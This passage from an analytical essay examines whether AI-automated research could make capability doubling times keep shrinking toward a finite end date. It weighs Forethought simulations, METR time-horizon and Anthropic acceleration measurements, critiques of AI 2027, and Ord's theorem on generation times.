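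An experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model, gives more direct evidence that the loop is weak, at least for one kind of research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour to speed up training by 1%. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If this is typical, spending more on today's agents would soon stop helping. But the agents' results come from a single run on a single task, and better agents may level off later.

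### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used the values from Ho and Whitfill to estimate what would happen once AI did all the research. They forecast that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, based on a short calculation in their supplementary material.

They average the exponents for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They assume that the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software quality, and they leave out any limits from computing power or data. The feedback exponent is then

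ε = 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39

Each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, which gives the shrink ratio of 0.76 used earlier. For the pace to rise tenfold, quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly software improvements currently double training efficiency:

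4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Under a pure power law, about two months would then remain, which is one-tenth of the 19 months to the end date. This calculation works for the equation that Chan and colleagues use because its exponents are constant and it includes no other limits on progress.

Chan and colleagues' full argument does not support a forecast for those last two months. The 17 months depend on r staying constant, and they say r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. They also say the equation breaks down near its end date because researchers have to solve some problems one after another. In the equation, once the pace has risen tenfold, the next doubling takes only two weeks, but large training runs can now take three months or more.

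The 17-month figure also has a weakness. It uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make research 2.6 times as fast. λ is supposed to capture duplicated work, which should make the speedup less than twofold. Ho and Whitfill call estimates above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too poor to determine the exponents separately. They hope that the ratio of the exponents, r, is more reliable.

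We can keep r, replace λ, and calculate how many months pass before the pace has risen tenfold. The next table shows the results if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| r | λ = 1.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 27 months | 37 months | 72 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 23 months | 44 months |
| 1.9 | 11 months | 14 months | 27 months |

With some duplication of work, the forecast of 17 months becomes one of two to four years, even though r is the same.

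The calculation is cautious in another respect. It assumes that the first doubling takes as long as a doubling does today, with mostly human researchers, but full automation could suddenly increase research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could produce about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that could take a person up to a working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems needed no more computing power to run than current ones. If this made software progress eight times as fast from the first day, all the times in the table would be divided by eight, and 17 months would become about two.

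### A simulation with a jump and a ceiling

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes such a jump and also lets r decline as software improves. The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant from then on. Each run draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

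| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| λ, reduced because computing power is fixed | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The estimate of the immediate speed-up is based partly on a survey of five researchers, whose answers for AI progress as a whole ranged from twofold to twentyfold. Forethought also used a simple economic model, which gave a fifteenfold speed-up of software progress. Forethought chose a median below fifteenfold because less capable AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

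The median for r starts from the same estimate for image recognition, 1.4. Forethought doubles it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raises it to 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining. It then lowers it to 3 because there will be no extra computing power for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer get larger hardware to invent new methods for. Finally, it lowers r to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030. The final figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. If one of them is badly wrong, r could easily be below 1 or above 2.

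The ceiling on training efficiency is even more speculative. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. AI could close that gap and then become more efficient than the brain, for instance by learning from better data. Combining such gains, Forethought estimates that training efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion (6 to 16 orders of magnitude).

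Each doubling of software subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. With the median inputs, the first shrink ratio is 2^(−0.05), or about 0.97. r falls from 1.2 to 1 after one-sixth of the doublings up to the ceiling, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last. No run has an end date, because every run has a ceiling.

Forethought reports the probability of several years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, happening in a short period. It assumes that software has recently accounted for half of all progress, so three years of AI progress require six years' worth of software progress. The last column gives the probabilities if software progress sped up once and then kept a constant pace, to separate the effect of the feedback loop from that of the initial speed-up. These probabilities are calculated from Forethought's range for the initial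 speed-up, which it spreads evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Outcome | Forethought's simulation | Immediate speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The two columns are almost the same over one year because doubling times shorten in some runs and lengthen in others, and these effects roughly cancel. The 57% therefore mainly reflects how much a very large AI workforce would immediately speed up research, and it would be much the same if doubling times did not shrink. Only the four-month figures depend strongly on the feedback loop.

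Forethought also ran a version in which some software gains go into shortening training runs, and the results hardly changed. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and the chance of ten years' progress within one year rose to 32%. However, this version also started with a higher r and more room for improvement. Forethought says readers should take at most one significant figure of its results seriously.

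### If research needs computing power

AI researchers would need chips to run experiments, so doubling their number with a fixed stock of chips would less than double research effort. Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter using the Cobb–Douglas form, in which extra labour can always partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, as they estimate for OpenAI, r for labour alone is only one-third as large. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The average exponents that gave Chan and colleagues a shrink ratio of 0.76 now give 1.46.

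The objection is stronger still if labour cannot make up for computing power at all. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this using changes in the relative prices of the two. According to Ho and Whitfill, they reached opposite conclusions with two versions of their model. In one, experiments can be smaller than the biggest training runs, and labour is a good substitute for computing power. In the other, experiments have to grow with those runs, and the two inputs are strong complements, so research can go no faster than the supply of chips allows, however high r is. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

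Defenders of the loop reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm so efficient that a researcher could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop. This argument holds if experiments of a fixed size remain informative. But the same algorithm would let companies train a much more capable model on their largest cluster, and if researchers have to test ideas at that scale, they can run no more experiments than before. Chan and colleagues make the same point and conclude that greater efficiency does not by itself remove the bottleneck.

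Another reply is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This is evidence for the reply, but it concerns how one method behaves as computing power increases. A researcher looking for a new method has to know which of several will work best at full size, and small tests can be misleading about that. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains at high computing power but relatively small ones at low computing power.

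Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, capability would stop rising if the stock of chips were fixed, however good the algorithms became. They also offer the counterargument that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If that growth stopped, researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

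AI researchers might also waste less computing power. Forethought suggests that they could catch errors before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on techniques that need little computation. These changes could speed up research considerably, but most can happen only once. For doubling times to keep shrinking, each new generation would have to get still more out of the same chips.

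I expect the truth to lie between the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model, because researchers already use small experiments for some questions and large ones for others.

The data do not yet show which kind of question limits progress more.

### The estimates side by side

Every shrink ratio under 1 in the table below is for a scenario in which AI does all the research. The ratios are calculated with the earlier formulas, and only for sources that give λ or a value to use instead.

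| Estimate | Strength of the feedback | Shrink ratio q | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, image recognition | r = 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | λ not given | After full automation |
| Forethought, best guess for fixed hardware | r = 0.5 to 2 | λ not given | After full automation |
| Ho and Whitfill, effort measured by papers | r = 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.76 with average exponents | After full automation, no shortage of computing power |
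| Ho and Whitfill, effort measured by OpenAI's inputs | r = 0.96 | λ not given | After full automation, no shortage of computing power |
| Ho and Whitfill, papers, with a two-thirds weight for computing power | r = 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.46 with average exponents | After full automation, fixed computing power |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 of the threshold | λ not given; 1.35 if λ = 1 | Now |
| Chan and colleagues | r = 1.39 | 0.76 | After full automation, no shortage of computing power |
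| Forethought, simulation with median inputs | r = 1.2, then falling | 0.97, then rising above 1 | After full automation, fixed computing power |

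## Are the measured doubling times of AI capability getting shorter?

Public measurements show that AI has improved faster since 2024, but they do not show that doubling times keep getting shorter. METR's time horizons doubled at irregular intervals in 2025 and early 2026, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a fairly steady rate since it sped up in 2024. The best evidence of a further speed-up comes from inside Anthropic, where METR estimates that models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, but a single change of pace is not enough to calculate a shrink ratio.

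### Three averages that look like a series

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, using 228 tasks instead of 170. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR then fitted an exponential trend to three periods.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

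Each of these numbers is an average over many doublings, so the three can't be read as successive doublings. If they could, the two-doubling formula would turn the last two into an end date 89²/(131 − 89) = 189 days away, in August 2026 if we count from METR's publication. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. That is six and a half doublings, and 131 days is the average over all of them. The periods also overlap, so the newest models count in all three fits.

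A single drop in the doubling time is enough to produce such a sequence of falling averages. Suppose the horizon doubled every 210 days from 2019 to the end of 2023, and every 90 days in 2024 and 2025. The average doubling time through 2025 would be 152 days measured from the start of 2019, 111 days from the start of 2023, and 90 days from the start of 2024.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days with the older set of tasks and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so have a slightly different underlying trend.

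METR has also compared the exponential trend with a hyperbola, the curve that has an end date. Its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that the exponential fitted much better. The comparison used models released up to March 2025, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of later models.

### From one record to the next

A better check compares models that set successive records. The next table uses the record-setting models in METR's January data, followed by Claude Opus 4.6. Each doubling time comes from the rise in the horizon between one model and the next and the number of days between their releases.

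| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 50 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 137 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 188 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | 63 days |

The doubling time rose twice and then fell to a third of its previous value. Over the whole year it averaged 97 days, close to METR's fit for the period since 2024.

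These are rates between releases, but the two-doubling formula uses the lengths of completed doublings. If we assume steady growth between releases, the horizon went from 60 to 120 minutes in 50 days, from 120 to 240 in 145 days, and from 240 to 480 in 115 days. The first two doublings give no end date, because the second took longer. The last two give one about 440 days away. These lengths vary far more than the 20% scatter assumed earlier for the trend test. With 50% scatter, detecting a shrink ratio of 0.9 would take 11 doublings instead of six.

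The 63-day figure is especially uncertain. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by making the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. The 719-minute horizon for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the 320-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 does not. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the last doubling time would be 49 days.

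A different choice of tasks moves the estimate much further in the other direction. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models generally change by only 5 to 10%. Most of the difference comes from a handful of machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. On one of them, training a small chat model, the success rate rose from 0 to 100%. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on the public tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. If we use 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 and leave Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, the last doubling time becomes 170 days, and the apparent acceleration almost disappears.

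METR tried other reasonable analyses of the same results, and most also lowered the recent horizons. Some alternative curves reduced them by up to 35%. The estimated lengths of the longest tasks are also probably too high, because the highest values in a set of noisy estimates tend to be overestimates. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest. Such errors affect the most capable models most, so they can make a steady trend appear to bend upwards at its end.

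The long-run doubling time is more secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with uncertain human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number does not change the doubling time. But if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would vary with task length and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

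Even a perfectly measured horizon may not rise evenly with ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Some of the fast growth in that period may therefore come from measuring ability by task length, and steady gains in ability would have produced longer doubling times afterwards.

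### The series stops at 16 hours

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. The original series therefore became unreliable when a change in the doubling time would have been most interesting.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. This is fast progress, but the doubling time is roughly constant, so it does not support a steady shortening.

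The update also included open-ended work that matters for AI research. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models more easily on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which provides a clear training signal. A horizon measured on such tasks can grow quickly while models' ability to choose a good research question improves more slowly.

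In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is even wider in ordinary work. He looks at OpenAI's internal research tasks and the task length at which its AI systems succeed 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, this length grew much more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart. Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may give harder work to better models. Still, these tasks are closer to what a research loop has to speed up than are tasks chosen because a computer can grade them.

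### Would horizon doublings shorten anyway?

*AI 2027* predicted that doubling times might get shorter even without faster research. Its original model gave about 45% weight to the case described earlier, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. One reason was the apparent speed-up in METR's data, but an argument about long tasks mattered more.

The argument is that tasks lasting months or years depend mainly on the same general skills: planning, breaking a problem into parts, and noticing mistakes. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which an AI system has to learn one subject at a time. Once it has the general skills, further doublings in task length should be easier. Under the 10% rule, each doubling is 10% easier than the last. The step from one month to two comes about five doublings after the step from one day to two, so it is about 60%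 as hard.

titotal doubted this for people and even more for language models, which learn from enormous numbers of examples. Tutorials and worked examples are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for long ones. An amateur might finish a one-week programming job by following tutorials, but a one-year job may need someone with years of experience. titotal also objected that infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential, so a recent speed-up cannot single out the one with a constant 10% reduction.

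The choice of curve has a large effect on the forecast. The two main forecasters disagreed about how long a task an AI system would have to manage before it could replace a company's coders. One chose a month and a half and the other ten years. Starting from 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, constant doublings would reach those levels after 45 and 73 months. With the 10% reduction, they arrive after 29 and 37 months. The second target is 80 times as long as the first, yet it takes less than eight months more. (These figures count working hours and leave out any speed-up of research by AI.)

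In an extreme case of the same effect, the end date hardly depends on the starting horizon. titotal reports that a Reddit user changed the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date for superhuman coders was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. A mix of simulations should produce this result, because the starting horizon matters in those with constant doubling times and hardly at all in those that accelerate.

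AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. This defends the shape of the curve but gives no evidence for the 10%.

The forecasters also conceded titotal's finding that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards, and traced much of the problem to a bug in how the program calculated the speed-up from AI research. Fixing that bug pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. With all the corrections, including those prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

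The forecasters agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for shrinking doubling times, but said they should have given them *more* than 45% weight. They now rely on the argument from general skills and on a second argument about infinite horizons. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon becomes infinite. For the horizon to become infinite after a finite amount of progress, it must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

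This second argument is sound if AI does reach that level, but it doesn't establish when growth becomes noticeably faster than exponential. The horizon could grow almost exponentially until shortly before then, which the forecasters consider possible but unlikely. To choose a rate, one of them estimated the relative difficulty of different tasks without knowing what ratio the answers would imply. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the previous one. Comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. The new model uses a median of 0.92, which makes the full series of doublings 12.5 times as long as the first, compared with 10 times at 0.9 and 3.3 times at 0.7. The forecasters acknowledge that the evidence for any of these ratios is one person's intuition about coding tasks.

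The reply also clarifies that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% or 8% less progress in *effective compute* than the last. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If it grew at a constant exponential rate, with no feedback from AI to research, the horizon's doubling time would still shrink.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) models this effect, in which the horizon can accelerate by itself, separately from the feedback loop, in which AI can speed up research. Slower growth in computing power or staff can slow both, and users can switch the first effect off. The model forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the forecasters now expect AI to speed up research less before that point.

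Once AI has taken over the research, better judgement about experiments alone can keep shortening the doubling times, if it outweighs the extra effort that each new advance requires. In some simulations the acceleration fades, and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

### An infinite horizon without infinite capability

Ord points out that a time horizon can become infinite when reliability merely reaches 100%. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose an AI system makes fatal mistakes at random, at a constant rate for each hour of human work that a task contains. If the rate is x, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−xt). The 50% horizon is the length at which this chance is one half:

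horizon = (ln 2)/x

Now suppose developers reduce the failure rate by 0.01 every year.

| Year | Fatal mistakes per hour of task | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 17 hours |
| 1 | 0.03 | 23 hours |
| 2 | 0.02 | 35 hours |
| 3 | 0.01 | 69 hours |
| 4 | 0 | infinite |

The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third would take six months. This halving series has an end date in year 4 even though it involves no feedback. The doubling times shrink because the developers remove the same number of mistakes every year and the horizon is calculated by dividing by the failure rate, x. If they halved the failure rate each year instead, the horizon would double every year and have no end date.

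A horizon can become infinite even if an AI system still makes some mistakes. AI Futures Project notes that the 80% horizon is infinite if success rates level off above 80%, however long the task. It quotes METR's original paper, according to which an infinite horizon would mean that an AI system can do tasks that take people any length of time, but not that its capability is unlimited. The end date of a horizon curve can therefore mark a possible event, unlike the end date of a curve for software efficiency.

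Ord's other point is that exponential growth on one scale is linear growth on the logarithm of that scale. If A doubles every year, log₂ A rises by one every year. Someone who counted doublings of the logarithm would find that going from 1 to 2 takes one year, from 2 to 4 takes two, and from 4 to 8 takes four. The same progress therefore has a constant doubling time on one scale and a growing one on the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no good vertical axis for AI capability. To say whether progress is speeding up, one needs a scale on which every unit is an equal improvement, as every degree is an equal change in temperature, and benchmarks do not provide one.

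### A steadier trend on the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes closer to what is needed. Its points behave roughly like a logarithm of effective compute, so a steady rise in points corresponds to steady exponential growth, and an acceleration would show up as more points per year. The index's own doubling time is meaningless because its zero is arbitrary.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to rise faster after April 2024. It has since risen by a roughly steady 14 to 16 points a year, including the gains of 2026. At Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, that rate equals one doubling of effective compute every 103 to 117 days. On this index, then, the doubling time shortened once, in 2024, and has stayed about the same since.

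AI Futures Project also expects the index to rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, even though it expects time horizons to accelerate. If automation speeds up research, effective compute will grow faster and the index should steepen. The index is therefore better than the time horizon for detecting the loop, though growth in spending can also steepen the index.

### Two years of progress in one

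Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put its models below that threshold. The company's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. But according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at about 1.7 times.

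METR spent 11 weeks inside the company checking the August claim and reached a less reassuring conclusion. The main measure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, so this speed-up is in addition to the one that Epoch AI dated to 2024.

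METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of it came from using AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. People's quick guesses about their own productivity are unreliable, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

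If METR is right, this is the first good evidence that the loop itself has shortened doubling times. That would be harder to reconcile with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, but would not contradict it, because a loop at 0.56 of the threshold can still speed up research while AI's share of the work is growing. The speed-up would fade once that share stopped growing.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. Taking all this into account, METR estimates that the current pace is about double the earlier one, with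 a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Unreleased models change the shape of the curve considerably, making it steeper after October 2025. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. This difference may partly explain why Anthropic's index has accelerated while Epoch AI's, which scores publicly available models, has stayed near its trend. A company that is catching up with its rivals can also improve faster than the frontier as a whole.

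Growth can speed up once without continuing to accelerate. Suppose instead that doubling times began to shrink by a constant ratio in October 2025, starting from the old pace. On a smooth curve, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the end date. For the pace to average 1.9 times its old value over the year, the end date would have to be 15.6 months after the start, leaving 3.6 months by October 2026. The pace would by then be 4.3 times the old one, above METR's range of 1.3 to 3. This is only weak evidence against the curve, because METR's range relies partly on the same straight-line fit.

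A more direct check is to compare the gains in the two halves of the year. On that curve, the second half would bring about twice as many index points as the first. If the pace rose once and then stayed level, both halves would bring the same number. The three newest internal models all finished training in the second half, between July and October, and a few more models would help to distinguish the two cases.

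### What survives a change of scale

The date when an AI system first does a particular thing doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability, and neither does the order in which models reach a given benchmark score. A company that wants to know when AI will be able to reproduce a certain experiment without help can therefore time progress towards that event without deciding whether capability is growing exponentially.

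Any finding that doublings are shortening is less robust. Raising a measure to a positive power changes the shrink ratio but cannot turn shrinking doublings into growing ones, whereas taking its logarithm can. METR's "two years of progress in one" has the same weakness, because it assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024. Researchers can test this assumption with effective compute, by estimating how many times more computing power the old methods would have needed to get the same improvement and comparing that multiple across years.

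Changing the scale of measurement affects an end date less than a shrink ratio, provided that both scales become infinite at the same time. If software efficiency became infinite on some date, its logarithm would too. Failure rates and time horizons do not meet this condition, because the horizon becomes infinite when the failure rate reaches zero. Neither does a percentage score, which cannot exceed 100 even if the underlying capability keeps growing.

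A company could also measure the speed of research without a capability scale, by giving the same projects to teams with this year's AI systems and teams with last year's and recording how many weeks each takes. The ratio of the two times would show the speed-up, and it would not depend on how anyone scores the models. Repeating the comparison with each new generation would show whether the speed-up was still growing, though the teams with the older systems would have to work more slowly for a year.

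## What could end the shortening before the end date?

Doublings stop shortening when some part of the research loop cannot go any faster, or when capability approaches a limit. If each round of development has a minimum length, there is no end date, though capability may still rise enormously before rounds reach that minimum. For example, world population in 1960 was following a curve with an end date of 13 November 2026, but its growth stopped speeding up around 1963.

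### A shrink ratio that drifts towards 1

The earlier series of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months has no end date, although it starts like a halving series. An observer can tell the two apart by converting each doubling time into doublings per year. Here the rate rises by one each time, from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and 5, whereas in a halving series it would double each time, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16.

A pace that gains a fixed amount with every doubling is proportional to the number of doublings so far, and therefore roughly to log A. Ord's equation dA/dt = kA log(A) has the same property. Under this equation log A grows exponentially. If A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, then n doublings take

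12 × log₂(n + 1) months

The first three doublings take two years, the first seven take three years and the first 15 take four. The first five last 12, 7.0, 5.0, 3.9 and 3.2 months, so the shrink ratio (each doubling time divided by the one before) rises from 0.58 to 0.71, 0.78 and 0.82. Growth without an end date can still be fast, with 512 doublings in the tenth year alone.

Ord suggests that such a law could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from one another, because each one's contribution might then grow with the logarithm of A. He considers this a narrow case, since duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily slow growth below that rate.

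He also warns against inferring an end date from rising growth rates. Suppose capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. The first two doublings take about 3.5 and 1.8 months, so the two-doubling formula would put the end date about two months away, even though this growth pattern has no end date.

A drifting ratio does not rule out an end date either. If the n-th doubling takes 12/n² months, the lengths are 12, 3, 1.3 and 0.75 months, and so on. The ratio of each length to the one before also rises towards 1, but all the doublings together take only 19.7 months. Whether there is an end date depends on how quickly the ratio rises. One test is to subtract the ratio from 1 and multiply the difference by the number of the later doubling. The result is always 1 for 12/n, approaches 2 for 12/n², and grows without limit for a constant ratio. There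 is an end date if the result settles anywhere above 1. With noisy data nobody could tell 1 from 1.2, so the safest reading of a rising ratio is that the end date is later than the formula predicts, or that there isn't one.

### Infinitely many generations in a finite time

The equations so far treat progress as continuous. In reality, a better AI system speeds up research only after someone has built it and put it to work, so capability rises in steps, each one generation time long. Ord's theorem, published in August 2026, states that such a process has an end date if and only if it meets two conditions:

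- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level as the generations go by.

Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations fit before that date. This requires the generations' lengths to have a finite sum. Capability must also eventually pass every finite level, since it could otherwise level off below some limit. Together these conditions are sufficient, because for any level, some generation passes it and ends before the total time runs out.

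Falling doubling times are not enough to meet the first condition. A doubling time is the generation time divided by the number of doublings per generation. It can fall because generations get shorter or because each brings a larger gain, but only shorter generations can produce an end date. The next table compares two invented loops. In the left column, each generation takes half as long as the last and adds the same small amount. In the right column, the n-th generation takes 6/n months, and capability starts at 2 and squares with each generation.

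| | Halving generation times, fixed gains | Generation times of 6/n months, squaring |
|---|---|---|
| First four generation times | 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months | 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months |
| Capability after 5 generations, relative to the start | 6 times, in month 11.6 | 2 billion times, in month 13.7 |
| Capability after 10 generations, relative to the start | 11 times, nine hours before month 12 | about 10³⁰⁸ times, in month 17.6 |
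| End date | month 12 | none |

The loop with an end date has made almost no progress by the time its generations last only hours, while the loop without one grows far faster over any period that someone could observe. Ord uses a similarly lopsided pair to show how sharp the condition for an end date is. The comparison also shows that the theorem is a poor guide to danger, since a loop that doesn't meet the condition can still transform AI within a year or two.

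Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, so he regards super-exponential growth without an end date as the default. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows.

### A floor under the doubling time

If generations cannot become shorter than some minimum, and each brings at most a fixed number of doublings, then the doubling time has a floor. With a first doubling of 12 months, a shrink ratio of 0.7 and a floor of one month, the doublings last 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1, 2.9, 2.0 and 1.4 months, then one month each. The tenth ends in month 39.7, just before the model without a floor reaches infinity in month 40. Once the doubling time reaches the floor, growth is exponential, but it still multiplies capability by 4,096 a year through 12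 doublings.

| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings completed by month 40 | End of the tenth doubling | Growth per year at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | month 68 | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 7 | month 48 | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 10 | month 39.7 | 4,096-fold |
| 1 week | 14 | month 38.9 | about 5 million billion-fold |
| No floor | infinitely many | month 38.9 | – |

A one-month floor delays the tenth doubling by only 25 days, whereas a six-month floor delays it by two and a half years. A floor delays a given target only if some of the doublings on the way to it would otherwise have been shorter than the floor. Until the floor takes effect, doubling times are the same as in the pure model, so an observer cannot find the floor by timing doublings. Finding it before then requires examining how AI companies build their models and which steps cannot go faster.

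Ord expects an explosion to pass through similar phases. Growth accelerates while automation shortens generation times from human to machine timescales, then continues as a fast exponential, then levels off. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the middle phase would be linear.

### How a delay hides the loop, then limits it

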